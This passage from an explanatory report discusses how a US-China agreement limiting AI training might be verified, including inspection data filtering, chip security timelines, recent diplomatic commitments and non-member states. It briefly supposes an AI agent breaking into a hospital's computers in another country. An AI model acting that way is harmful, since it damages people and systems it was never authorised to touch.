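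Daley's answer is a requirement called "filterability", under which the monitoring system would separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected country could check what inspectors had collected, kept and passed on. For example, a power reading every minute gives inspectors more than 500,000 numbers a year, while a monthly report of "within the limit" or "over the limit" gives them only 12 answers. The sealed room in Cankaya's draft is meant to produce that kind of short answer.

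Daley warns that even short answers, taken as a series, could show how often a laboratory runs large experiments, especially if an analyst combined them with satellite images, job advertisements and records of chip purchases. Better AI would make such analysis easier, and a government could store the data until it had better systems. Filtering also makes an alarm harder to explain, because the filter may remove the information that would resolve it. Politicians who distrust the agreement could then demand more access, which would expose more secrets. Daley considers it unproven that filtering could withstand a determined government.

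MIRI's draft would expose the most information, because inspectors would see the code and data for every medium-sized run. Scher and colleagues accept the risk of leaks as one of its drawbacks. Inference-only chips should expose the least, but only after the old chips are gone, because inspectors could then concentrate on chip factories and pay less attention to how customers use the chips.

### Whether the checks could be ready in time

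The Oxford report by Harack and colleagues is among the most optimistic. It estimates that rules for data centres could become verifiable within a few years of serious effort. Other estimates are similar but have more conditions. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that good security features for chips would take two to five years to develop if they had to resist a capable government that feared getting caught. Weaker versions might take only months. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since that estimate, so they did not shorten it.

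Checking that chips only do inference is one method that still needs much work. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* calls for inspectors to meet at least one of three standards: account for more than 95% of the computation, wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, or reduce the room for hidden data in the model's answers to less than 0.01%. Its author knew of no prototype that met any of them. Even the 95% standard would be too loose for MIRI's draft, because the unexplained 5% of six months' computation on 16,000 H100s could hold about 12 forbidden training runs.

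The joint paper by Shih and colleagues, which researchers from China and Western countries published on 24 November 2026, makes no comparable forecast. It divides verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches, which correspond roughly to people examining a developer's work, technical proofs that a claim is true, and monitoring built into chips and data centres. The paper describes these approaches as complementary but varying in maturity, and discusses how the two countries could develop tools that both would trust. The researchers do not speak for their governments, but their paper shows that specialists from both sides can agree on what needs checking.

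Gladstone AI, which wrote an AI risk assessment for the American government in 2024, is much more doubtful about a treaty. Its founders, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, interviewed leading arms control negotiators and published the results under a title saying that the negotiators don't expect a US-China AI treaty. Jeremie Harris told Shapira about two obstacles: the Senate would have to ratify a treaty, and the technology to verify Chinese compliance does not yet exist. The brothers still think a deadly AI accident could push the two presidents into an emergency deal, and they want the United States to have enforcement tools ready by then.

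The Oxford report and the negotiators could both be right, because the report covers what engineers could build if governments tried, while the negotiators are discussing whether governments will try. The Senate is an obstacle only to a formal treaty, which needs a two-thirds majority there. Congress approved the first American-Soviet limits on missile launchers in 1972 by ordinary majorities in both houses. The missing technology is the more serious problem, since an emergency deal would leave no time to develop it.

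Some critics oppose a binding agreement even with better technology. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat while American companies obey the law. If so, that is a reason to reject any agreement based on promises, but not necessarily one with strong inspections. NIPP is right that there is an imbalance, because an American engineer who discovered a breach would find it easier to tell somebody than a Chinese engineer would. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks and voluntary norms but wants American officials to avoid binding commitments and verifiable metrics "at all costs".

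### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents after President Trump met President Xi in Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House version calls AI "super intelligence". Both provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with another round in November. Neither passage mentions limits on training, declarations or verification.

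An incident channel would help with accidents, such as an AI agent breaking into a hospital's computers in the other country, but not with detecting secret training, because a government would hardly report its own. The two sides also have to decide which incidents are serious enough to report and who will receive the reports. Chris McGuire, a former American official quoted by VOA, thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

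In November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. This item is the closest to safety principles. If the countries agreed on how to run a particular test, they could later require developers to run it, and inspectors would know what to check. But sharing good practice does not oblige anyone to run a test or show the other side the results.

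Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither country has an obvious way to check whether the other keeps that promise. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives a more general Chinese account, in which Xi called for the countries to work together to keep AI under human control. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that Trump rejected any "globalist" regulation of AI at the same summit, and that officials had yet to settle the details of the incident channel.

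It is unclear whether the dialogue's November round took place. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expects the talks to produce a set of flexible arrangements over at least one to two years, rather than a single arms control treaty. One reason is that neither country has a suitable institution ready. The American process for evaluating models is voluntary and incomplete. In China, several ministries share responsibility for AI, but none has clear authority to assess the most advanced models. Daley's secretariat would need such an institution in each country to collect the records.

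### States and companies that stay out

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. If China paused too, they estimate that the next country would need perhaps a couple of years. An agreement between the two countries would therefore gain time, but a long pause would require almost every other country to join.

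MIRI's draft uses access to chips as the main incentive to join. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but by default they would refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. Non-members could still rent chips in member countries, where inspectors would monitor their work, unless the members chose to forbid it. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips but cannot easily join treaties, could accept inspections through a special arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

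These measures would work best against countries that have few chips when the agreement begins. A country that already hosts large data centres could refuse to join and keep training models in them without importing anything. Satellites would probably detect the larger sites, but members would then have to either pressure a country that had broken no promise or leave its data centres outside the agreement.

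The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel obtained nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea did so after announcing its withdrawal. Scher and colleagues think even one such exception would be unacceptable for superintelligence, so their draft allows members to disrupt a non-member's project. That could mean military action against a country that had never accepted the rules. Fithian and Holliday have studied only a pause that both the United States and China want. Fithian thinks that if a superpower refused, others could slow it down by denying it chip-making equipment, but that imposing a pause on it would be much harder.

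Companies would have less freedom to stay out than governments, because national law would bind any company in a member country. A company could move its staff to a non-member country, but MIRI's draft requires the technical body to approve every transfer of chips. The company might rent chips there instead, which is why Daley thinks a real agreement would need the cooperation of every country with relevant chips or cloud services, not just the two governments that signed it.

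Countries without leading AI companies could also do some of the checking. Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that Australia would be a credible contributor because it has no leading developer to favour and would gain little from stealing a rival's methods. Australia hosts 21 stations of the network that monitors for nuclear tests, and its data centres could host experiments, such as testing whether patterns of electricity use distinguish training from other work. China would not regard Australia, a close American ally, as neutral, so an inspectorate would also need staff from countries that China trusts. The nuclear test network is a somewhat encouraging precedent, since it works even though its treaty has never come into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it.
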